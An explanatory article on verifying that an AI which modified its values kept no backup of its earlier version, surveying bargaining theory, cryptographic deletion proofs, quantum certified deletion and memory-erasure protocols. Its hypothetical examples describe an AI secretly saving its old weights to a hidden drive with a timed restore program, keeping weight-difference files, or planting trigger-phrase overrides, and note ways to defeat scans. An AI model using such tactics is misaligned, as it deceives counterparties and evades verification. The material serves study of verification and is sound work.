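# Verifying that an AI deleted its pre-commitment copies and backups

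## Why would an AI have to prove that it kept no earlier version?

Verifying deletion means checking that an AI which has changed its own values or weights has kept no way to restore its earlier version. The problem comes up in the theory of bargaining between AI systems. A person who makes a promise can later change their mind. An AI might be able to make a more reliable promise by rewriting the part of itself that would later want to break it, and showing the result to the other side. But software is easy to copy, and the rewriting doesn't bind the AI if it has kept a copy of its earlier version.

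*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives an example of two AIs, A, which wants only paperclips, and B, which wants only thumbtacks. Suppose each expects to get more of what it wants from an alliance than from rivalry, so they agree to rewrite their goals to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. B also agrees to let A use some of its factories once A has changed. A changes its goals, and B inspects them, finds them as agreed, and hands over the factories. But the night before the change, A saved a copy of its old self to a spare drive and left a small program running that would load the copy a month later. When the month is up, the program replaces the new A with the old one, which doesn't care about thumbtacks and now has B's factories.

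How sure B needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose B gains 10 from the deal if A stays changed and loses 90 if the old A comes back, and let q be the chance that the old A comes back. B gains on average only if 10(1 − q) is more than 90q, which means q has to be below one in ten. If B would lose 990 instead, q has to be below one in a hundred.

### Basic terms

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action, so that backing out becomes impossible or would leave it worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. Suppose an AI, A, wants another party, B, to believe that it has committed itself by deleting every earlier copy of itself. If A has done so but cannot prove it, A is committed but gains nothing from it. A could also keep a copy while B believes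 that none exists, in which case A is credible without being committed. A test that distinguishes these cases is as useful to an honest A as it is to B.

Hammond and colleagues count deletion among AI systems' advantages over people. An AI could earn trust by credibly committing to erase private information revealed to it, whereas people and organisations cannot reliably forget at will. They also observe that anybody can easily duplicate an AI system, which makes the erasure hard to believe.

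The *prover* is the AI that says it has modified itself and kept no way to revert, together with whoever runs its machines. The *verifier* is the counterparty that wants to check that claim. The *earlier version* is the AI before the promised change, and the *successor* is the AI after it, whether the prover altered the old system or built a new one.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on their *weights*, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Engineers routinely save the weights during training so that they do not lose weeks of work in a crash. Each saved file, called a *checkpoint*, can be used to run that version of the AI again. A company may therefore hold many old versions of its AI, on several storage systems, without meaning to deceive anybody.

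A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Anybody who runs it on the same file gets the same string, but changing a single weight gives a string that looks unrelated. SHA-256 is designed so that constructing two different files with the same hash is infeasible. If A and B have agreed on the hash of the successor, B can later confirm that a file matches the successor bit for bit, without keeping a copy to compare. But a hash doesn't show how many copies of a file exist. Even if B learned the hash of the earlier version and scanned A's drives for a match, A could defeat the scan by encrypting the checkpoint or changing one unimportant bit.

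### Where the problem came from

Early work on the goals of AI systems mostly predicted that an AI would protect its values from change. An AI that wants paperclips will judge any proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result, so it will usually keep its old goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, allows a few exceptions and credits one to Carl Shulman. In that exception, an agent in a conflict changes its utility function, the numerical measure of how much it values each outcome, so that it values retribution even when retaliating harms the agent itself. It then reveals its new preferences to its opponent. This deters the opponent because the agent would now carry out its threat.

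Four months later the same idea appeared in a discussion of cooperation. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, started with two companies that want to work together. They can trade, which involves the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and knowing too little about each other, or merge, which avoids some of those costs but adds the cost of getting managers and staff to serve the owners. Two AIs could merge without that last problem by building a new AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it all their information and physical assets. Each would only have to check the new AI as it was being built, which Dai thought much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running.

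For minds that cannot merge, Dai proposed that each member of a group modify itself to maximise one combined utility function. This should work as well as a merger if the agreement can be "enforced and verified", perhaps by a trusted third party. Groups formed this way would keep combining until two were left, and Dai asked who would then be the third party.

The comparison with merging also brings out why a kept copy matters so much when an AI modifies itself. After a merger, an old copy of A on a forgotten drive has no factories, since the new AI owns them. An AI that modifies itself keeps its assets, and if the earlier version comes back it gets them too. (A merger depends on the parties handing over everything, so it does not escape the problem completely. An AI could hold back a computer as easily as a file.)

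Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, published that September, gives a case in which the weighted average fails. One AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and otherwise nothing, and the other has the same goal for staples. An AI that maximised the sum would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the worse odds would refuse to merge. It would agree only to an arrangement that gave it close to an even chance, such as a coin toss that the new AI was built to respect. If the two used self-modification to carry out such a toss, each would have good reason to agree beforehand. Once the coin had landed, though, the loser's earlier version would get nothing from keeping the deal and might get something from breaking it, so a backup made before the toss would be most useful to the losing side.

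Miller and colleagues gave the fullest account of why an AI would do this. In their basic two-step game, the AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it, but once she has been nice, giving her the reward no longer serves the AI's interest. Alice foresees this and is mean instead, which leaves the AI worse off than if it could have bound itself. The promise becomes believable if the AI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. States face the same difficulty. *freeing thucydides*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how neighbours may promise not to exploit a state that disarms, but can break the promise at will once it has. An AI that could rewrite its values might be able to bind its future self, which a rising state cannot do.

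Miller and colleagues argue that, by the standard of its old utility function, an AI can gain more by changing its values than by adopting new behaviour alone, because other agents react to the change in values. This gain depends on others seeing the change, so they must be able to observe the utility function at least in part. The AI therefore also has a reason to cheat, since by the standard of its old values it does even better if others falsely believe that it has changed.

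B cannot rely on A's record, because reputation does not remove the temptation to betray. An AI may gain enough from one betrayal to make up for the trust it loses. Miller and colleagues add that an AI able to modify itself has less to lose, since it could win back trust afterwards with another visible modification.

An AI could cheat by really changing its utility function but arranging for the change to be reversed later. Miller and colleagues imagine a virus, hidden near the AI's code, that restores the old utility function after a while. The successor would not want this, so the reversal would have to be involuntary. In the short story that opens their paper, an AI remembers having changed its values honestly, but realises that its past self could have planted false memories along with a mechanism for switching back. It uses a good deal of computing power to search itself for such a mechanism.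 The successor's testimony is therefore weak evidence for B, because the successor could answer every question honestly and still be wrong. But if the change was real, the successor wants the old version gone as much as B does, so it has a strong reason to help with the search.

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could let others observe the change by showing its code, or by submitting the code to a program that reveals only the AI's utility function. They also think that an AI's actions will tend to reveal its values. These methods provide evidence only about the AI that is running. A stored checkpoint takes no actions, and B learns nothing about it by reading the code that A has chosen to present.

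Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, was more doubtful about the whole approach. Early discussions assumed AIs with neat, readable source code, but AI built by training large networks may be as opaque as a brain. Even if an AI rebuilt itself to be readable, it would take a lot of effort to make sure that it had not first "secretly changed something relevant in the environment". A footnote mentions processes that an agent started earlier and that are now separate from it, and A's timer and spare drive are an example. Leskelä thought it impossibly strict to demand that an agent hide no relevant information when it commits itself. B's demand is narrower because it covers only things that could bring the earlier version back, but those may still be anywhere.

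Leskelä also considered a trusted third party, an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the AIs it judges. The AIs would build it together so that none of them could bias it. Such an arbitrator might work out what a network intends to do, but it would have no special advantage in finding a drive that nobody had told it about.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* is more hopeful. The commenter once thought that checking a neural network was pointless, because the agent could modify itself again or build another agent. The commenter now suggests that the check may be enough in some situations if the agent has committed in advance to using that particular network, for instance through a blockchain. This would help where the public record controls something of value, such as money that only the registered network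 can spend. It would not help with A's factories, because whatever program A's computers were running would still control them.

More recent theory has mostly left this question out. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values as commitments but assumes for simplicity that every commitment is fully credible. DiGiovanni expects real AIs' commitments to be less credible than this, but doubts that the difference qualitatively changes the most promising ways of preventing conflict. That may be right for a general model of bargaining, but a deal like the one between A and B can happen only if the commitment is credible.

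### Four claims to check

To make its promise good, A has to establish four separate things:

1. The successor that A and B agreed on is what A's machines are running.
2. No copy of the earlier version remains in storage.
3. No *rollback path* remains, meaning anything short of a full copy that would let somebody restore the earlier version.
4. The successor has no *hidden override*, a concealed mechanism in its weights or software that brings the old behaviour back on a signal.

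A could meet any three of these and cheat on the fourth. It could show B a file with the agreed hash while the earlier version went on running the factories. It could run the right weights and keep a checkpoint. It could delete every checkpoint but keep a file of differences, made by subtracting each new weight from the old one. A search for the earlier version would miss that file, but A could recover the earlier version by adding the differences to the successor's weights, which its machines already hold. Or A could delete all of this and train the successor to act on A's old values whenever a certain phrase appears.

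The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. A can show B what its machines are running, for example with signed statements from the hardware, known as attestation. For stored copies and rollback paths, B has to establish that none exist anywhere A could have put them. A hidden override poses a different problem, because B may have the complete weights and still not find it. If a language model reads text as fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible inputs twenty fragments long, too many for B to try.

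B needs to establish only once that no copy or rollback path exists anywhere, because nothing would then be left to copy. But A could load different weights later, so B has to keep checking what is running. The successor might also openly change its own values again. Miller and colleagues note that a thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust an ally whose new fondness for thumbtacks could vanish at the next modification. The agreed successor therefore has to be one that would refuse such a change.

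### Three kinds of prover

How much of this B can check depends on which computers A controls. Checking is easiest if A runs on B's own machines or on those of somebody they both trust. B can then read the drives, record what goes in and out, and overwrite everything but the successor when the modification is done. Leskelä's worry about the time before the inspection still applies, since A may have sent a copy elsewhere before it moved to those machines.

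An AI with assets worth bargaining over would more likely run on its own machines. Suppose A gives B a complete list of these, which we call A's *declared machines*. B may send them questions or even visit them, but if B asks a machine what files it holds, software that A controls writes the reply. There may also be many machines. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI operating across light-years would have to store its code in many places, and one that serves customers from a few dozen data centres has to do the same.

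The hardest prover to check is one that may also have *undeclared machines*, meaning computers or storage it left off the list. B cannot rule this out by checking only the declared machines, because their responses can be the same whether or not there is a drive in a rented locker. The drive needs no electricity or network connection until someone uses it. B would have to look for evidence outside the declared machines, such as purchases, power use or people who know about the drive, or write the agreement so that a surviving copy could do little with what it got back.

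## Can any message prove that a file was destroyed?

No exchange of ordinary digital messages can prove that a file no longer exists. Anyone who holds a file can copy it, and someone who kept a copy can send exactly the same messages as someone who had deleted every copy. Quantum data is an exception because the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying it freely. This exception would cover an AI's weights only if the AI had never held them in ordinary digital form.

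### The second-copy argument

Suppose B designs a test to find out whether A has deleted its earlier version. B may ask as many questions as it likes, set A calculations and time the replies. The test still fails, for the following reason:

1. An honest A deletes every copy of the earlier version and then takes the test. For the test to be of any use, B has to accept this A almost every time, say with probability 0.99.
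2. A dishonest A first copies the earlier version to a spare drive and unplugs it. From then on it does exactly what the honest A would do, which includes deleting every other copy.
3. The unplugged drive has no effect on the machines that reply to B. They send the same messages at the same times as the honest A's machines would. If the test involves chance, they send each possible message with the same probability.
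4. B decides on the basis of the messages alone, so it accepts the dishonest A with probability 0.99 too.

In symbols, P(messages | copy kept) = P(messages | no copy kept). By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely either way should not change B's estimate. If B thought there was a 30% chance that A had hidden a drive like this, its estimate should still be 30% after seeing the messages. In the deal where B stood to gain 10 or lose 90, B needed that chance to be below 10%, so no test of this kind could have made the deal worth accepting.

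Cryptography doesn't help, because the argument holds whatever the messages contain. A can sign a statement that it has deleted the file, but the dishonest A can sign the same statement. More computing power would not help B either, since the messages contain no information about the drive.

Cryptographers agree that no message can prove that every copy of an ordinary file was destroyed. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) explain in *Proving Erasure* that a storage company cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because nobody can detect the copying of ordinary data. Kundu and Tan (2020) point out in *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* that a certificate of deletion for ordinary data can show at most that one copy is gone. In NTT's *Ensuring Safe and Secure Information Communication for the Future* (2026), the cryptographer Ryo Nishimaki calls proving that no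 copies remain a "devil's proof". Nishimaki adds that companies regularly back up all their data, so a deleted file may come back when somebody restores a system after a fault.

Encrypting the file only delays the problem. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the key may leak later or somebody may break the encryption, and anyone who kept the encrypted file could then read it. Destroying the key doesn't solve this, because A could have copied the key just as it could have copied the file.

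### What would break the argument

A needs somewhere to store a spare copy. Proofs of secure erasure use this: if B knew for certain that A had one terabyte of memory in total, B could make A fill it all with random data, leaving no room for anything else. But B's total would be wrong if A also had a drive B didn't know about, such as one in a rented locker.

The argument also assumes that B sees only messages. An inspector who finds the drive, or a receipt for it, has evidence that the honest A would not have produced. B would be in an even better position if its own equipment had recorded everything going in and out of A's machines since before the earlier version existed, because A could not have made the copy unobserved.

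Finally, A has to be able to copy the file. A can always copy ordinary bits, but there is no general way to copy an unknown quantum state.

### Proving that a file still exists

Proving that a file still exists is much easier than proving that it was destroyed. Juels and Kaliski's *PORs* describes *proofs of retrievability*, which let the customer of an online archive check that the archive still holds a file without downloading it. In the simplest version, the customer picks a secret random key before handing over the file, computes a hash of the key and the file together, and stores the key and the hash. Later the customer reveals the key and asks the archive for the hash. The archive could not have computed the hash before it had the key, so a correct answer shows that it still has the file. But each key works only once, and the archive has to read the whole file for every check, which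 is slow if the file is large.

The main scheme in "PORs: Proofs of Retrievability for Large Files" checks whether an archive still holds a file by reading only a small part of it. The customer encrypts the file and hides random blocks, called sentinels, among the encrypted blocks. Because encrypted data also looks random, the archive can't tell which blocks are sentinels and so can't keep only those. To run a check, the customer asks for the blocks at some of the sentinels' positions. If the archive has lost a fifth of the file, each sentinel has about a one in five chance of revealing the loss. The chance that 100 sentinels all come back intact is then 0.8^100, or about one in five billion.

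Checking the sentinels would probably not reveal the loss of a few bits. Before storage, the customer therefore adds an error-correcting code, which is extra data for repairing small amounts of damage. In a typical case, sentinels make up about 2% of the stored file, and the file grows by about 15% overall.

Juels and Kaliski define possession using an *extractor*, an algorithm that can query the archive any number of times. If the archive can pass the checks, the extractor must be able to rebuild the file from the archive's replies. The archive could still refuse to return the file after passing every check, but it could not have passed without being able to produce it.

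One proposal from 2026 would apply this to retired AI models. A company would register a fingerprint of a model's weights when it archived them, and then regularly publish a short proof that it still had the matching file. The proposal puts the cost of storing a model of several terabytes for thirty years at about $10,000. The company could cheat by registering a file of zeros and carefully preserving that, so an auditor would have to confirm that the registered file was the real model. (A policy of this kind would conflict with a deal like A's. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, so an AI built on one of them could not honestly promise that its earlier version was gone.)

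B could use the same method to check that A still stores the agreed successor, but B can't use it to show that A has lost the earlier version. If B asks for sentinels from the old file and A gets them wrong, A might be guessing because it no longer has the file, or it might have the file and be giving wrong answers on purpose. An archive has every reason to answer correctly if it can, because failing the check loses it a customer, whereas A wants to fail and can do so while keeping the file.

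### Proving deletion with quantum states

The quantum counterpart of a bit is a *qubit*. A single particle of light, or photon, can serve as one, with its polarisation (the direction in which the light wave vibrates) standing for 0 or 1. The sender can choose between two codes, called *bases*. The rectilinear basis might use horizontal for 0 and vertical for 1, while the diagonal basis uses the two slanting directions.

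A receiver who measures the photon in the sender's basis gets the right bit. Measuring in the other basis gives 0 or 1 at random and destroys the original bit. The receiver cannot tell from the photon which basis the sender used, and cannot copy the photon to try both bases because of the *no-cloning theorem* of physics.

Coiteux-Roy and Wolf use these facts in a simple test of deletion. B writes its message in the rectilinear basis and inserts trap bits at random positions in the diagonal basis. It sends all the qubits to A and keeps a secret list of the traps. To delete the message, A measures every qubit in the diagonal basis and announces the results. B compares them with its list at the trap positions and ignores the rest. A short message with two traps would work like this:

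| Position | What B prepared | Result if A deletes | Result if A reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | message bit 1 | random | 1 |
| 2 | trap bit 0 | 0 | random |
| 3 | message bit 0 | random | 0 |
| 4 | message bit 1 | random | 1 |
| 5 | trap bit 1 | 1 | random |

Suppose B sends 1,000 qubits, of which 40 are traps. If A deletes the message, it gets all 40 trap bits right. If A reads the message, it measures every qubit in the rectilinear basis, which gives it the 960 message bits but destroys the trap bits. When B asks for proof of deletion, A has to guess each trap bit, with a one in two chance of being right. It passes all 40 checks with probability 2^-40, about one in a trillion.

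That figure applies only to a prover that reads everything in the simplest way. If A reads one of the 1,000 qubits, it has a 4% chance of hitting a trap, and even then it guesses correctly half the time, so it passes with probability 0.98. If it reads a random half of the qubits, it passes roughly once in 100,000 attempts. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf describe their protocol as only partly secure because B can be confident that A did not read most of the message, but not that A read none of it.

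A can also measure at an angle halfway between the two bases. Whichever basis B used, each result then has probability cos²(π/8), about 0.854, of matching the bit B prepared. Behera, Sattath and Shinar (2021), in *Noise-Tolerant Quantum Tokens for MAC*, studied a signing scheme built from the same kind of qubits and found numerically that the best attack on a single qubit succeeds at about this rate. With 40 traps, A would pass with probability 0.854^40, about one in 560, and would read each message bit correctly about 85% of the time. B would need about 175 traps to reduce A's chance of passing to 2^-40.

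The usual remedy for partial leaks is to pass the data through a hash function that mixes all the bits, so that someone who knows only some of them learns almost nothing about the result. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf could not use this method because the user in their setting would have had to keep a secret that was longer than the message.

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, made the remedy work by designing a form of encryption in which the recipient deletes the message before getting the key. The message itself never goes into the qubits:

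1. B prepares qubits that hold random bits, some in the rectilinear basis and some in the diagonal basis.
2. B hashes the rectilinear bits to produce a mask as long as the message. It sends A the qubits together with msg ⊕ mask ⊕ u, where u is another random string and ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying.
3. B keeps the key, which includes the list of bases, the diagonal bits, the choice of hash function and u. If A later receives the key, it can measure the rectilinear qubits correctly, compute the mask and recover the message.
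4. To delete the message instead, A measures every qubit in the diagonal basis and sends B the results. B accepts if the share of errors at the diagonal positions is below a set limit, which allows for some noise in the equipment.

Broadbent and Islam define security by comparing a case where B encrypts the real message with one where B encrypts a string of zeros. A produces a certificate of deletion, then receives the key and guesses which case it is in. A scheme is secure if the chance that B accepts the certificate and A then guesses "real message" is almost the same in both cases. They proved that their scheme meets this standard even if A has unlimited computing power.

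The proof relies on a form of the uncertainty principle. For n qubits, and leaving out a small allowance for error, it reads:

H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n

X stands for the results of measuring in the rectilinear basis, and E for everything the cheat has kept. The first term is the cheat's remaining uncertainty about X, in bits. Z stands for the results in the diagonal basis, and Z′ for the certificate. The second term is the number of extra bits needed to work out Z from Z′. If the certificate is nearly perfect, the second term is close to zero and the first must be close to n, so the cheat knows almost nothing about the bits behind the mask.

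Certified deletion works only if A produces the certificate before it gets the key. If A had the key while it still held the qubits, it could measure each qubit in the basis it was prepared in, read the message and still produce a perfect certificate. Certified deletion therefore shows that A has given up its chance to read a message, but it cannot make A forget one it has already read.

### Weights that the prover already has

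A's earlier version began as an ordinary file, because A or its makers trained it on ordinary computers. A could encode the weights in qubits, measure them as the protocol requires and give B a valid certificate, all while keeping the original file on the spare drive. If A had prepared the qubits itself, it would already know the trap bits and would not need to measure the qubits. B could insist on preparing the qubits, but it would have to work from a file that A supplied, and A could keep a copy.

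The result would be different if B, or somebody B trusted, had held the earlier version first and had given it to A only as qubits in secret bases. A valid certificate would then show that A had no readable copy anywhere, however many undeclared machines it owned, because A could not have copied the qubits. But whoever prepared the qubits would know the weights in ordinary form. A would have to trust that party to delete its own copy, because the second-copy argument means the party could not prove it had done so.

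A also has to run the earlier version, or there is no point in having it. Once A has the key and reads the weights, it can save them to a drive, so the scheme is useful only if A can run the weights without ever reading them.

One way to do that is *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and get an encrypted answer. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (Poremba, 2022) combined it with certified deletion. An AI run this way could not act on its decisions until somebody with the key had decrypted them. If B held the key, it could stop the earlier version at any time by refusing to decrypt, but few AIs with assets to bargain over would accept this. Homomorphic encryption also takes far more computation than running the same network normally.

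Another approach is *quantum copy protection*, which encodes a program as a quantum state that the holder can run as often as it likes but can't turn into two working copies. Aaronson's *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) showed that this cannot work for any program that can be learned from its inputs and outputs, because a pirate could run the protected program many times and write an ordinary program that does the same. It also proved that every other efficient program can be protected, but only if all the parties can use a certain idealised quantum black box. According to *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020), later work found some contrived programs that cannot be protected even though they are not learnable. That later work also offered a weaker form of protection, software leasing, in which a pirate may copy what the program does but the owner can detect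 it.

It is unclear which side of Aaronson's line a large neural network would fall on. A also wouldn't need an exact copy. If A could train an ordinary network on the protected version's answers and get one that pursued the same goals, the protection would have failed for B's purposes. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) reports that researchers still haven't agreed on the best definition of copy protection even for decryption keys, which are much simpler than neural networks.

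The closest anyone has come to a quantum encoding of weights prepared by their owner is a design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning* (Sulimany, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2024). The owner sends a neural network's weights to a client as very faint light. The client combines the light with its own data, measures only the result it needs and sends the rest back. Measuring any more than that adds noise to the returned light, and the owner uses this noise to calculate the most the client could have learned about each weight.

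Sulimany and colleagues simulated the design on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It classified more than 96% of the digits correctly, compared with 98% for the same network run digitally, and leaked less than 0.1 bits per weight. They note that networks normally need about 8 bits per weight, and the most heavily compressed ones need 1, so the leak is well below both. But optical fibre always loses some light, and the owner cannot tell this loss from theft. Over a local or city network that loses up to three quarters of the light, the upper limit on the leak rises to 4 bits per weight, which no longer rules out a usable copy.

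The client in this design never stores the weights, because the owner sends them again for every calculation. If B supplied A's weights this way, the earlier version of A would stop running when B stopped sending them, and A would have nothing to delete. But A would then have depended on B to run at all before the deal, so it could hardly have been an independent party with factories to offer.

### Theory and experiments up to 2026

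In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, B needed trusted quantum equipment, and only B could check the certificate. Later work removed these limits one at a time. Kundu and Tan designed a version that is secure even if the honest parties do not trust their own quantum devices, which would matter if B had to buy them from a supplier that A might have influenced. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues, 2021) extended certified deletion to public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. It also gave a version in which the sender needs only ordinary communication.

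Public-key encryption relies on hard mathematical problems, so a deleted message might become readable if somebody solved them later. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Khurana, 2022) shows how to prevent this for several kinds of encryption. The method assumes that the recipient can't solve the problem before deletion, but once the recipient provides a valid deletion certificate, even unlimited computing power would not recover the message.

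Checking on data that the owner doesn't want to delete yet is a separate difficulty. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (2025) introduced a way for the owner to check, without destroying a stored quantum message, that nobody has stolen it. Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, made such checks possible for an owner with no quantum equipment. The owner exchanges ordinary messages with a server, whose quantum computer prepares the encrypted state. Anybody can check the certificate of deletion, and the owner can also retrieve the data and delete it from the server in one step.

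In exchange, the owner gets a weaker guarantee. The ordinary messages that set up the quantum state also determine it exactly, and the server can keep those messages forever. Kalai and Raizes therefore think protection against unlimited computing power is unlikely to be achievable in this setting. The guarantee depends on the difficulty of *learning with errors*, the problem of solving equations that contain small random mistakes. Cryptographers believe this is hard even for quantum computers. But a promise between AIs may have to last a very long time, and if A saved the messages, it could wait for a better algorithm.

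The number of qubits needed has been another obstacle. Until recently, schemes that met the standard definition of lasting security without idealised assumptions needed many qubits for each bit of the message, and more for higher levels of security. At 128 qubits per bit, the 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion weights would take about 140 trillion qubits. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues showed how to get close to one qubit per bit for long messages, which would reduce the total to a little over one trillion. Schemes that use a more complicated kind of quantum state, including those for software leasing, would need about four qubits per bit.

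Experiments are a long way behind these numbers. Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023), in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*, carried out the first test of certified deletion, using photons with different amounts of twist in their light waves. A photon can have many such states, so it can carry more than one bit. They tried sets of two, four and eight states:

| States per photon | Measured error rate | Highest tolerable error rate | Message bits per message photon |
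|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96% | 11.00% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 18.93% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 24.70% | 1.85 |

All the error rates were well within the limits, so the physical principle works. But only about 1,000 photons a second got through the equipment. Even if each had carried 1.85 bits of the message, sending 140 gigabytes would have taken about 19 years.

The experiment also had no quantum memory to store the photons, so the recipient had to read or delete each one as it arrived. Hufnagel and colleagues suggest uses that suit this limit, such as a software licence that the sender transmits repeatedly and the recipient deletes each time until it wants to use it. An AI running on quantum-encoded weights would instead have to store about a trillion qubits for as long as it used them. In May 2026 Nishimaki described the research on proof of deletion as purely theoretical, with no machines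 yet available to test it on.

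## How can a machine prove that its memory holds nothing else?

A proof of secure erasure fills a machine's whole memory with the verifier's random data, which leaves no room for an earlier version of the AI. It covers only the machine the verifier tests, because a copy stored elsewhere takes up none of that machine's memory.

Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), for cheap sensors that might have picked up malware. Searching a sensor for malware is unreliable because the malware may control the sensor's answers. They proposed overwriting everything on the sensor, checking that the overwrite had worked, and then installing clean software.

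### Filling the memory with random data

The simplest version of the protocol has three steps:

1. B sends the device n random bits, where n is the size of all its writable memory, and the device stores them.
2. Once B has sent the last bit, the device sends all n bits back.
3. B compares them with the bits it sent.

The device must not start replying before B has finished. Otherwise it could send each bit straight back and store almost nothing.

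Suppose the device secretly keeps b bits of old data. The other n − b bits of its memory can be in 2^(n−b) states, and each state leads to one reply. B picked one of 2^n equally likely strings, so the device returns the right one with probability at most 2^(n−b)/2^n = 2^−b. A device that kept 100 bits, or about 13 bytes, would pass with probability at most 2^−100, however much computing power it had.

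This argument depends on B knowing the memory's true size. If A's machine can hold 1.2 terabytes and B believes it can hold only 1, A can hide the 140 gigabyte checkpoint in the extra 200 gigabytes. Perito and Tsudik assume that the attacker can change a device's software but not its hardware, and note that no software check can work against an attacker who can change both. This assumption is reasonable for a sensor with a virus, but much harder to accept for an AI that buys and assembles its own machines.

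The data also has to be impossible to compress. Random data meets this requirement because it has no patterns. If B instead filled the memory with ordinary program code, which has many patterns, A could compress it and use the space saved. Perito and Tsudik mention that researchers had defeated earlier ways of checking devices by compressing the legitimate code to make room for malware.

Finally, the device must get no outside help during the test. If it were connected to another computer, it could send B's data there as it arrived and fetch it back when B asked for it.

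Even an honest device cannot overwrite the program that receives and returns the data. Perito and Tsudik put this program in a small read-only memory, where malware cannot change it. Their version took up about 11 kilobytes, plus 200 bytes of working memory.

The test leaves the memory full of noise, so B must then send the software the device should run. B can avoid sending a second large file by encrypting the new software and using the encrypted file as the fill. Without the key, the device cannot tell the file from random data or compress it. Once the device has passed, B sends the key and the device decrypts the file. In A's case, the file could be the agreed successor, so the machine would have the successor right after proving that it held nothing else.

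### Sending a shorter reply

The device could reply with a short fingerprint of the data instead of all of it, but an ordinary hash would not prove that the device had stored the data. Common hash functions read a file one block at a time and keep only a short running result. The device could update this result as B's data came in, throw the data away and still give the right hash.

Kazana (2012) warns in *Security against space-restricted physical attacks* that a security proof can miss this attack. Cryptographers often model a hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary box that takes a complete input and returns a random output, always the same one for the same input. Because the box needs the whole file at once, the unsafe protocol looks safe in this model. Kazana avoids the problem by applying the hash function only to short inputs.

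Perito and Tsudik instead use a *message authentication code*, a fingerprint that depends on a key. The key, which is at least 128 bits long, is the last part of the fill. The device cannot start the calculation until the key arrives, and by then it needs to have stored everything else. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, receiving the fill by radio took about 59 seconds. Computing the code took another 28 seconds with the fastest function they tried and about 90 seconds with the others.

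### Checking a random sample

B can save more work by checking only some of the data. If a machine has used a fraction f of its memory for something else, it is missing that fraction of the fill. Each time B asks for a randomly chosen block, the machine has it with probability 1 − f, so it passes c challenges with probability

(1 − f)^c

If 1% of the data is missing, 299 challenges will detect it with 95% confidence, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. B has to choose the blocks after the machine has filled its memory, because otherwise the machine could store only those blocks.

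| Share of the data missing | Challenges for 95% confidence | Challenges for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Memory size affects the number of challenges needed only by determining what share of the memory the hidden data takes up. A 140-gigabyte checkpoint fills 14% of a one-terabyte machine, so B would need 20 challenges to detect it with 95% confidence. In a 500-terabyte storage system, the same file takes up 0.028%, and B would need about 10,700 challenges for the same confidence. Perito and Tsudik describe a sensor with 5,120 blocks of memory, 51 of which hold malware. Checking 512 blocks would detect the malware with a probability of about 99.4% (the paper gives 99.94%, which does not match its formula).

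These answers can change B's estimate, unlike an exchange of messages with a party that may own a hidden drive. Suppose B believes that A could keep a file only on this machine, where it would take up 1% of the memory, and thinks there is a 30% chance that A has kept it. After the machine passes 299 challenges, B's estimate falls to about 2% by Bayes' rule. That is well below the 10% B needed when it stood to gain 10 or lose 90. If B stood to lose 990 instead, its estimate would have to fall below 1%, which takes 373 challenges.

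Instead of leaving out whole blocks, A could try a trick such as dropping a few bits from every block and guessing them when B asks. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, 2024) proves that no such trick gains much. In a device with 100 kilobytes of memory, divided into 3,200 blocks of 256 bits, hiding 6 kilobytes uses up the space of 192 blocks. By the paper's formula, however the device encodes the rest, its chance of failing each challenge is almost certainly at least 179 in 3,200.

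### Computing the fill from a short seed

Sending a fill as large as the memory is slow if the memory is large or the connection is poor. B could instead send a short random seed and have the machine compute the fill. But if block number i were the hash of the seed and i, A could keep the seed, leave its old weights where they were, and compute each block when B asked for it. The fill therefore has to be practical to compute as a whole but slow to compute one block at a time.

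Cryptographers achieve this with a *graph*, a set of nodes with arrows between them that never form a loop. A node's *parents* are the nodes whose arrows point to it. Each node has a *label*, which is the hash of the node's own number and its parents' labels:

label(v) = h(v, label(p₁), …, label(p_d))

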